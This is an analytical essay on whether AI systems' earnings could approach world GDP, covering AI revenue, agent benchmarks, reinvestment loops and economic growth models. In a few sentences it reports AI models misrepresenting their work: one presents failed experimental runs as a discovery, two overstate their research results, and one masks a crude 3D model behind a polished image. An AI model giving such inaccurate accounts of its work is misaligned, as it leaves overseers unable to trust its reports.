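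With these adjustments, real AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and 28-fold in 2025. Multiplying 2023's AI GDP of $41.9 billion by both factors gives $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of US GDP.

A town with two products shows how this happens. Its barbers give haircuts and its AI writes reports, in roughly the same proportions as in the real data.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 250,000 at $30 = $7.5 million | 250,000 at $30 = $7.5 million |
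| AI reports | 1,000 at $10 = $10,000 | 750,000 at 8 cents = $60,000 |
| AI reports at 2023 prices | $10,000 | $7.5 million |

The AI now writes 750 times as many reports. At the 2023 price of $10 each, they would be worth as much as all the haircuts. But customers pay $60,000 for them, or 0.8 percent of what they pay for haircuts.

The $7.5 million figure is misleading because people would not have bought 750,000 reports at $10 each. Those who paid $10 in 2023 presumably had an important use for a report. Most of the later reports sold only because they cost 8 cents, and many are probably worth little more than that.

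Customers do get more from the reports than they pay. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, their gain from cheaper reports is

(new spending − old spending) ÷ (elasticity − 1).

Sales rose 750-fold as the price fell 125-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.37. The gain is therefore $50,000 ÷ 0.37, or $135,000 a year. That is more than twice what customers pay, but far below $7.5 million.

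The $31.2 trillion figure also depends heavily on the choice of 2023 as the base year. If Korinek and McKelvey had used 2025 prices, AI GDP would have been $251 billion in 2025 and only about $340 million in 2023. The growth rate would be the same, but AI would no longer appear to have caught up with the American economy. So the $31.2 trillion is useful for showing how fast the quantity of AI output is growing, but it is a poor guide to how the value of that output compares with the value of human work.

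Most AI output is an input to something else, such as a lawyer's contract or a shop's website, and Korinek and McKelvey say economists don't know how much it improves the final product. They therefore don't claim that AI produces as much value as people. As an upper bound, they estimate that the gains in quality would have added two percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and four in 2025 if they had all passed straight into final products.

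They compare AI's position to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. A country that exports coffee might double its harvest and push the world price down so far that it ends up poorer. AI output has grown enormously while its price has collapsed, so most of the growth doesn't appear in AI's income.

The comparison is only partly right, because the island's income has risen. In the example, the AI's earnings would have bought 333 haircuts in 2023 and would buy 2,000 in 2025. The relevant increase for Karnofsky's argument is this sixfold one, not the 750-fold increase in reports written, because AI workers or their owners would use their earnings to buy land, chips and human help.

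AI output also may not have improved as much as test scores suggest. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. A small error in the yearly adjustment has a large effect when it compounds. If the true yearly gain were half as big, the $31.2 trillion would shrink to a quarter of that, or $7.8 trillion, after two years.

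They expect the gap between the two totals to matter more if AI becomes a close substitute for human labor. Until now, sellers of AI have competed mainly with last year's AI, which gets cheaper very quickly. If customers instead compared an AI accountant with a human one, the AI accountant's price might fall more slowly, and growth in the quantity of AI work would then produce growth in income. Whether this happens depends on competition between AI companies as well as on the AI's ability.

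### What AI companies sell

Revenue avoids most of these problems, because customers have actually paid it. The two leading companies that sell mainly AI are OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | Almost 3 times | 12 times |
| Latest annualized revenue | $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |
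| Annualized revenue as a share of 2026 world GDP | 0.04% | 0.06% |

Their combined annualized revenue is about $131 billion, or 0.1 percent of world GDP. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers have paid over the past year.

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, in a filing with the US stock market regulator (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 1,127% from a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic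 reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026).

At 45 percent a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would grow about 4.4-fold in the next year, compared with 12-fold at its pace over the whole year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply. OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly changed in the two months to the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

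The companies also count sales differently. In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure had been adjusted to include the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do.

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The AI company reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under Anthropic's method, but $80 of revenue under OpenAI's. If both companies used Anthropic's method, their combined revenue would be about $151 billion, still only 0.12 percent of world GDP. Value added is the same under both methods because it excludes the $20.

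Profit also depends on how it is defined. Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), but a 24/7 Wall St. headline gives an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, often including share-based pay.

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. A company that spends much more on computing than it earns from customers could have negative value added. On Korinek and McKelvey's island, it would still contribute a lot to GDP, because they treat spending on computing for training as investment.

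Korinek and McKelvey's estimates also look high compared with actual sales. They put AI services revenue at $164 billion for 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic together took in only about $5 billion in the third quarter of that year, or $20 billion at an annual rate. Much of the difference is probably computing that large technology companies used in their own search engines and advertising, or gave away. For example, ChatGPT's free users add to AI GDP but pay OpenAI nothing. Some of the difference may also be error in the estimates.

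No reliable total exists for the whole sector, partly because companies like Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of other products. Adding chipmakers' sales would count the same money twice. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), a July report from the research firm PitchBook, estimated that customers would spend $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026 on the models and other software that AI agents use. Even if the rest of the sector sold as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the total would be about 0.2 percent of world GDP.

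The two companies' sales would have to double about ten times to match world GDP. At roughly their recent pace of 4.5-fold growth a year, that would take less than five years. But few companies have kept up such growth for long, and all the limits on demand described in the previous sections would start to matter well before sales reached that level.

AI work costs customers far less than human work, so revenue understates how much work AI does. But Karnofsky's claim depends on earnings. By Epoch AI's method, OpenAI's computers could run about 13 million AI workers at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $50 billion of revenue comes to less than $4,000 a year for each of them, while the claim requires $394,000.

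### Agents doing whole jobs

Most of this revenue comes from people who use AI as a tool and check its work themselves. Karnofsky's AI workers would have to complete jobs without that help. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how often AI agents can do so.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected 550 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace, and narrowed them to 240, worth $143,991 in total. The work includes product designs, architectural plans, animated videos, data analysis and web applications. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some were much larger.

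An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce everything the freelancer produced. Three human experts then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Almost half of the failed projects were of poor quality, such as childish drawings, and more than a third were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. Scores have risen quickly since then.

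| Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The newest figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports it alongside 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more before it gets close to 100 percent.

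Some of the improvement comes from giving agents more resources. In 2025, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July results, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

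We can use these budgets to estimate what an agent would have earned as a freelancer. The average project was worth $600. If clients paid only for acceptable work, and agents did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would have earned 15.8 percent of $600, or $95 per project. An agent that spent its whole $150 budget would have lost money. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the agent would earn an average of $248, leaving a $98 profit if it again spent $150. Across all 240 projects, it would collect about $59,000 and keep about $23,500, for projects that paid people $144,000.

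That doesn't include the cost of checking the work. A seller would want to send clients only the good work, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI can't yet reliably identify it. Its automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted 6.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude block. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

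The people who originally did these projects earned about $22 an hour on average. Karnofsky's 300 million AI workers would each need to earn $45 an hour around the clock, so an agent that completed every project at the freelancers' prices would have to work at least twice as fast as they did. Competition would probably push those prices down. Demand for freelancers is also changing as clients use AI. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

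### Why other tests give higher scores

In the same month that agents completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, OpenAI published a much more encouraging result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models produced work approaching the quality of human experts' work, and the models' scores were rising steadily.

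Another test, APEX-Agents, gives agents tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5 percent. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents, but about 21 percent on the freelance projects.

The type of work explains part of this. Bankers and lawyers mostly produce documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models. Many of the freelance projects involve video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which require an agent to operate professional software and look carefully at the result. The time the work takes people seems to matter less. Agents did at least as well on long freelance projects as on short ones, although they usually do worse on longer programming tasks.

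The tests also leave out much of what people do in these occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. The freelance index, for example, excludes any project in which the freelancer had to talk to the client during the work, so it doesn't test the added difficulty of a client changing the requirements partway through.

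Results also depend on how the work is scored. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where all three work, and graded them by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November.

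A small improvement in quality can cause a large jump in the amount of acceptable work. Suppose a project has ten requirements, an agent has the same chance of meeting each one, and the client accepts the project only if the agent meets all ten.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts the project |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.5% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

These acceptance rates are close to the best scores from October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. So the 16-fold rise in the share of acceptable projects doesn't mean that agents became 16 times more capable. For the same reason, AI earnings could rise suddenly in an occupation where AI has seemed useless for years. Epoch AI had to drop one of its tasks, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now uses AI for part of that work.

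Employers still have to decide whether switching is worth the cost. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that tests of this kind show what is technically feasible, but companies also have to pay to connect the AI to their systems and run it. A model that could do a bookkeeper's tasks might generate no revenue at a firm that keeps its records on paper.

### Running a shop

Running a business is harder in a different way, because mistakes accumulate and nobody provides instructions. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose what to sell, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves.

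The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it didn't take the offer. In a second trial later in 2025, newer models had more software and other AI agents to help them, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

AI did better in a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which models started with $500 and ran a vending machine business for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but it lost money in its worst run. The simulated customers also couldn't flatter it or invent reasons for a discount, as Anthropic's employees did.

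Both businesses were tiny, and the models are more than a year old, so these tests are weak evidence of what the best agents could earn now. But they show that being good at separate tasks doesn't guarantee a profit. The agents that traded cryptocurrency with real money could likewise analyze markets and place orders, but most of them lost money.

### The $36 billion "agent GDP"

Yang quotes an estimate that AI agents around the world were producing value at a rate of $36 billion a year in July 2026, which would be 0.03 percent of world GDP. The estimate of this "agent GDP" comes from Forsy, a startup that makes software to help agents learn from their work.

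Forsy bases its estimate on the size of each country's economy rather than adding up payments to agents. It estimates what share of work people do on computers, how much of that agents could do, and how much companies already have them doing. It infers the last of these from signs such as how many businesses use AI. Finally, it decides how much of the work's value to credit to the agents rather than to the people and software around them, and subtracts the agents' costs.

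An estimate like this is very sensitive to its assumptions because it multiplies several uncertain fractions. If each of four fractions were 50 percent too high, the result would be five times too high. In its own calculation, PitchBook also assumes that agents do about 1 percent of the work exposed to AI, but it values that work at $200 billion. Its total is larger partly because it doesn't separate the agents' contribution from everyone else's.

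The $36 billion also fits badly with the rest of the report. Forsy estimates that agents generate about $4 of value for every dollar spent on running them. At that ratio, agents producing $36 billion of value would cost about $9 billion a year to run, but PitchBook estimates that customers are spending $80 billion to $100 billion on the software agents run on. At least one of these numbers must be very wrong, or they must cover very different things. Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of the AI economy's size, even though they include a lot of work that isn't done by agents.

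### Arthur's second economy

People have been predicting a machine economy as large as the human one since before modern AI. In *The second economy*, the economist Arthur (2011) described how computers had taken over processes that people once handled. When a traveler puts a card into an airport machine, for example, computers check her booking, seat and security status and adjust the plane's weight distribution within a few seconds. Arthur called these automatic processes, taken together, a second economy, and in a later essay he also called connected machines, software and processes a "virtual economy".

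Arthur made a rough forecast of the second economy's size. US output per hour had been growing by 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies credited 65 to 100 percent of that growth to digital technology. He therefore assumed that computers would add 2.4 percent to output every year. At that rate output doubles in 30 years, so by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the whole physical economy had been in 1995.

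US output did roughly double between 1995 and 2025, after inflation. But Arthur had assumed a constant workforce, and US employment grew by around 30 percent, so output per worker rose only about 60 percent. If digital technology caused 65 to 100 percent of that increase, the second economy in 2025 was about 40 to 60 percent as large as the 1995 economy.

The forecast was too high, mainly because productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s. Some economists suspected that official statistics were missing the benefits of the internet and free digital services. Korinek and McKelvey cite studies that found the statistics did miss some of these benefits, but not enough to explain the slowdown.

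The 40 percent figure is not comparable to today's much smaller AI revenue, because Arthur credited computers with all the extra output they made possible, whoever received the income. Most of that income went to the people who used the computers and to their customers. The owners of computers receive only about 3 percent of US private business income, according to Jones and Tonetti. If a nurse can see twice as many patients because software handles her paperwork, Arthur would credit the software with half of her output, even though the company that sells it might receive only $50 a month.

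## How fast earnings could be turned into more AI workers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales would have to double about ten times to match world GDP. Karnofsky expected growth like this to pay for itself, because the owners of AI workers could spend their earnings on chips that run more AI workers. If so,

yearly growth in AI workers = profit per worker × share reinvested ÷ cost of adding a worker.

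For example, if each worker makes a profit of $1,000 a year, its owner reinvests half, and another worker costs $5,000, the population grows by 10 percent a year.

### With today's costs

Shulman estimates that an H100 chip costs about $30,000. If its share of the building, cooling and network costs another $15,000, the total is $45,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the chip can do the work of about 15 people, each working eight hours a day, so adding one AI worker costs $3,000. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner must set aside $600 a year per worker to replace it, and electricity and upkeep might cost another $100 a year.

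OpenAI's revenue is just under $4,000 a year for each AI worker its computers could run at the end of 2025. That leaves a profit of $3,300, before paying for staff or research. If OpenAI could reinvest all of that profit continuously, the number of workers would grow at a rate of 110 percent a year and double in about eight months (0.69 divided by the growth rate). If OpenAI reinvested half, the number would double in 15 months.

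This assumes that new computers start work the day someone pays for them, but a large data center takes about two years to build. By the time it opens, the population has grown, and the new computers are a smaller addition to it. With a two-year wait, the growth rate g is the solution to

g × e^(2g) = growth rate without the wait.

| Yearly earnings per AI worker | Doubling time with no wait | With a two-year wait |
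|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6.9 years | 8.2 years |
| $4,000 (roughly OpenAI's revenue) | 8 months | 19 months |
| $29,200 ($10 an hour) | 4 weeks | 8 months |
| $131,400 ($45 an hour, as Karnofsky's claim requires) | 6 days | 5 months |

Raising earnings from $4,000 to $131,400 makes the loop 40 times faster if there is no wait for construction, but less than four times faster if there is. Construction would therefore limit how fast even very profitable AI workers could multiply. They would also need chips that factories may not have made yet. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at a time using the best models, or billions using efficient open models.

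So far, profits from AI have paid for little of the growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, so it had no profit to reinvest. The world's AI computing capacity still grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months, because investors and large technology companies paid for it. They are betting on future profits and could stop if those profits looked less likely.

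### When earnings fall as the numbers grow

The table also assumes that each worker's earnings stay fixed while the population doubles repeatedly. Suppose instead that the price elasticity of demand for AI work is 2, the optimistic case for programming. Earnings per worker then halve each time the number of workers quadruples. The next table starts with 13 million AI workers earning $4,000 each and assumes that owners reinvest everything without delay.

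| AI workers | Earnings per worker | Profit per worker | Doubling time at that point | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | $4,000 | $3,300 | 8 months | $52 billion |
| 52 million | $2,000 | $1,300 | 19 months | $104 billion |
| 208 million | $1,000 | $300 | 7 years | $208 billion |
| 425 million | $700 | $0 | Never | $297 billion |

The loop stops when a worker earns only enough to cover its running costs. By then, total earnings are almost six times as high as at the start, but only 0.25 percent of world GDP. If the elasticity were 0.5, the loop would stop at 31 million workers, and total earnings would have fallen to about $22 billion.

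Cheaper computing would start the loop again. If all the costs fell tenfold and the elasticity stayed at 2, the population could grow to about 42 billion workers earning $70 a year each, or $3 trillion in total. But reaching $118 trillion this way would take 67 trillion AI workers, about 8,000 for every person alive, each earning $1.76 a year. It is hard to imagine enough work for them all, and long before then, AI workers would probably need to take on kinds of work that they can't do now.

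### Adding research to the loop

AI research could help with both problems, because it can make AI workers cheaper to run and able to do more. It can also feed on itself, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency leads to a further fraction f of a doubling, then

total doublings = 1 ÷ (1 − f), as long as f is below one.

When f is 0.5, the AI population doubles twice, which is why it leveled off at four times its original size in the earlier example. If f is one or more, the gains never shrink.

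In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the technological loop, different kinds of research help each other. For example, better AI software can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

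A simplified example with invented numbers shows why adding the loops together matters. Suppose the software loop again gives an f of 0.5, and AI's help with chip design adds 0.3. The total is 0.8, which gives five doublings, so efficiency rises 32-fold and then levels off. If extra research spending from higher income adds another 0.3, the total is 1.1 and efficiency never levels off, although it would with any one of the three loops alone.

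Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI and assumed that AI did all software research and just 5 percent of research in other fields. Growth became infinite within six years, which again means only that the model stops being useful at that point. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over new research tasks fast enough.

It is unclear whether the real economy meets the condition. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers still need to estimate a condition of this kind for a model with economic feedback, and to measure the returns to research when growth isn't steady. Existing estimates mostly come from periods in which the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year, and they may not apply when that number grows a thousandfold.

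Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers are useful only if they can work on separate parts of a problem at the same time and then combine what they find. Standard models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Suppose a project needs 100 independent experiments, followed by ten that each depend on the result of the one before. One researcher who does an experiment a day takes 110 days. A hundred researchers take 11 days, and a million would take just as long. Faster researchers would still help, as long as the experiments themselves could run faster. The article still predicts that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it seems.

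Another possibility is that AI has mainly been making the easy discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches saves the picker a lot of time at first, but none once those apples are gone. For research to keep speeding up, each generation of AI has to make harder discoveries, not just make the easy ones faster.

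### How well AI does AI research

The 2026 evidence on this is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can decide which experiments to run, a skill that researchers often call taste. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. The comparison used the best human attempt on each task, and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as those attempts. AI's efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

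This is good evidence for the research loop, because AI companies spend much of their computing on experiments. A lab that got the same results from half the experiments would in effect have twice as many research chips. But someone else chose the eight tasks and decided how to score them.

AI did much worse when it had to come up with a new idea. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

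In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Companies' reports of their own progress are also hard to interpret. In October, Google DeepMind said that AI was writing most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and investment.

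That is roughly what we would expect if coding is only part of the work. If a researcher spends a third of the day writing code and AI makes this instant, the researcher gets at most 1.5 times as much done, and less if there aren't enough chips for the extra experiments. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The newest models may help more than the ones in the October report, or "major" and "significant" may have meant different things.

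In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's October report, unless labs differ a lot in how much AI helps them.

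If they are right, the research loop could be running at full strength within about a year, which would greatly affect how many AI workers the world's chips can run. We could infer less from it about what customers would pay the AI workers, so we need economic models to estimate that.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues simulated three possible futures for the US economy between 2026 and 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. It does 90 percent of this without a person involved, for less than half of what a person would cost, and no new kinds of cognitive jobs appear. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

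They don't report how much income AI earns, but their equations imply that

AI's share of income = 0.6 × fraction of people's tasks that AI takes over × √(AI's cost ÷ human cost).

The 0.6 is labor's share of income before AI, and the square root comes from the model's elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI fully automates 27 percent of tasks at 45 percent of the human cost, so its share of income is 11 percent. Higher returns on capital raise this to about 12 percent. The AI rows below use the same calculation, with GDP figures from *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's guide to the model.

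| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Share of income earned by AI | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Income earned by AI | $0.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
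| Income of human workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI earns about a quarter as much as American workers do. That is still far more than the roughly $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together sell worldwide today. These estimates leave out income from AI that people use as a tool for their own tasks, because the model counts it as wages.

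AI's share could keep growing after 2030, but not by much without robots. If AI took over all cognitive work at the same 45 percent of the human cost, its share would be about 25 percent, not counting any rise in returns on capital. If its cost then fell to 1 percent of the human cost, its share would drop to about 4 percent.

The scenarios differ mainly because Korinek and colleagues chose different values for how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and a typical respondent's answers imply something close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. Just over half of respondents expected that AI could run a small online business with no employees by then.

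The model represents reinvestment by how readily people supply more capital when it pays better. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI if that rise increases supply by only 1 percent, and 43 percent higher if capital is available without limit at the usual return. But AI's income is between $5.1 trillion and $5.2 trillion in each case, by the same calculation. More plentiful capital raises output but lowers the return that AI's owners earn on each machine.

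Research adds very little, raising the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. The model's research budget is a share of GDP, so it grows by about a third. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the gain takes decades to arrive. Research also depends on physical tasks, and new ideas don't help AI take over more tasks. The assumptions about what AI can do already include any gains from AI improving itself.

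Korinek also worked with Davidson on the paper that found a singularity within six years, so the two models' results differ because they treat research differently, not because rival groups disagree. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. According to Anthropic, more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

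### Tools or agents until 2045

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares two imaginary economies over 20 years. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can make more of them by buying computing hardware. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing can also make the number of agents grow faster than the hardware.

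Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values. Agent World grew by 5.8 percent a year on average and Tool World by 2 percent. By 2045, Agent World's GDP was about 3.6 times as large. The averages are high partly because growth exploded in a few simulations. Agent World's median growth was 4.6 percent a year. In about 2 percent of simulations, Tool World came out slightly ahead, because the agents needed so much computing that there were few of them.

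Labor of all kinds earns 65 percent of income in this model, and AI agents share it with people in proportion to the work they do:

AI's share of income = 65% × work done by AI ÷ work done by AI and people.

With an American workforce of 160 million, the number of agents would have these effects if each did as much as one person.

| AI agents | Share of income earned by AI |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4% |
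| 160 million | 33% |
| 530 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 56% |
| No limit | 65% |

Many of the simulations had millions to billions of agents by 2045, so AI earned anything from a tiny share of income to most of it. Unlike in the Anthropic Institute's model, adding agents never reduces their total pay, because the agents can do every job that people do.

The number of agents depends most on how much computing each one needs, which also had the largest effect on the difference in growth between the two worlds. Sytsma tried values from 0.00001 to 0.01 full-time agents for each petaFLOP-day of computing, which is what a computer running at 10^15 FLOP per second does in a day. Epoch AI's central estimate is that GPT-5 could do about 60 days of human work with that much computing. That is roughly a quarter of a working year, more than 20 times the top of Sytsma's range. So if AI could do all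 work as efficiently as GPT-5 did the tasks it was good at, Agent World would probably grow faster than in the simulations. But AI can't yet do all work, and some jobs, such as nursing, may need far more computing, as well as robots.

Partial automation of research also helped much less than near-complete automation. The gains were small when agents made up 10 to 50 percent of researchers, but when agents made up more than 90 percent, Agent World's growth by 2045 was more than 15 percentage points higher than Tool World's. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but this pattern could explain how AI might write most of a company's code for a while without much effect on the company's progress.

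### What a planner would invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives reinvestment the largest role. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to spend each year on chips, data centers and AI research, with the goal of maximizing people's consumption over time. More computing power allows AI to do more kinds of tasks and supports more digital workers, which raises output and leaves more to invest. In the model, computers cost more to build when the planner builds them quickly.

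By default, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of the world's output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives $25 trillion as the best amount to invest in 2025, which is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centers. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* cites another default result, that the world economy would grow by 23 percent in 2027.

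Investment in 2025 was far below $25 trillion, so the default dates can no longer be met. The planner invests that much because it knows AI will pay off and counts the benefits to everyone. A real company doesn't know whether its next model will sell, and if it does, customers and rivals get much of the benefit. *GATE* has optional settings that reduce investment to account for both problems.

An even more important assumption is that AI without a body can do any task once it has enough computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would probably need robots for some tasks, and considers the 20 percent figure unrealistic. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. On the other hand, it doesn't include progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. After working with the model, Epoch AI came to think explosive growth was possible in more situations than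 it had expected.

We can't calculate AI's share of income from this model, because it has no wages or prices. The planner doesn't need to sell anything, so even when output in the model is enormous, we can't tell whether the owners of AI workers would earn enough to pay for the next data center.

| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most | AI's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US GDP 32% higher by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work and no physical work | About 12% |
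| Sytsma, Agent World | US GDP about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045 | Agents can replace any worker, and need little enough computing | Up to 65% |
| *GATE*, default settings | World growth of 23% in 2027 | AI needs only computing to do any task, and a planner invests trillions at once | Can't be calculated |

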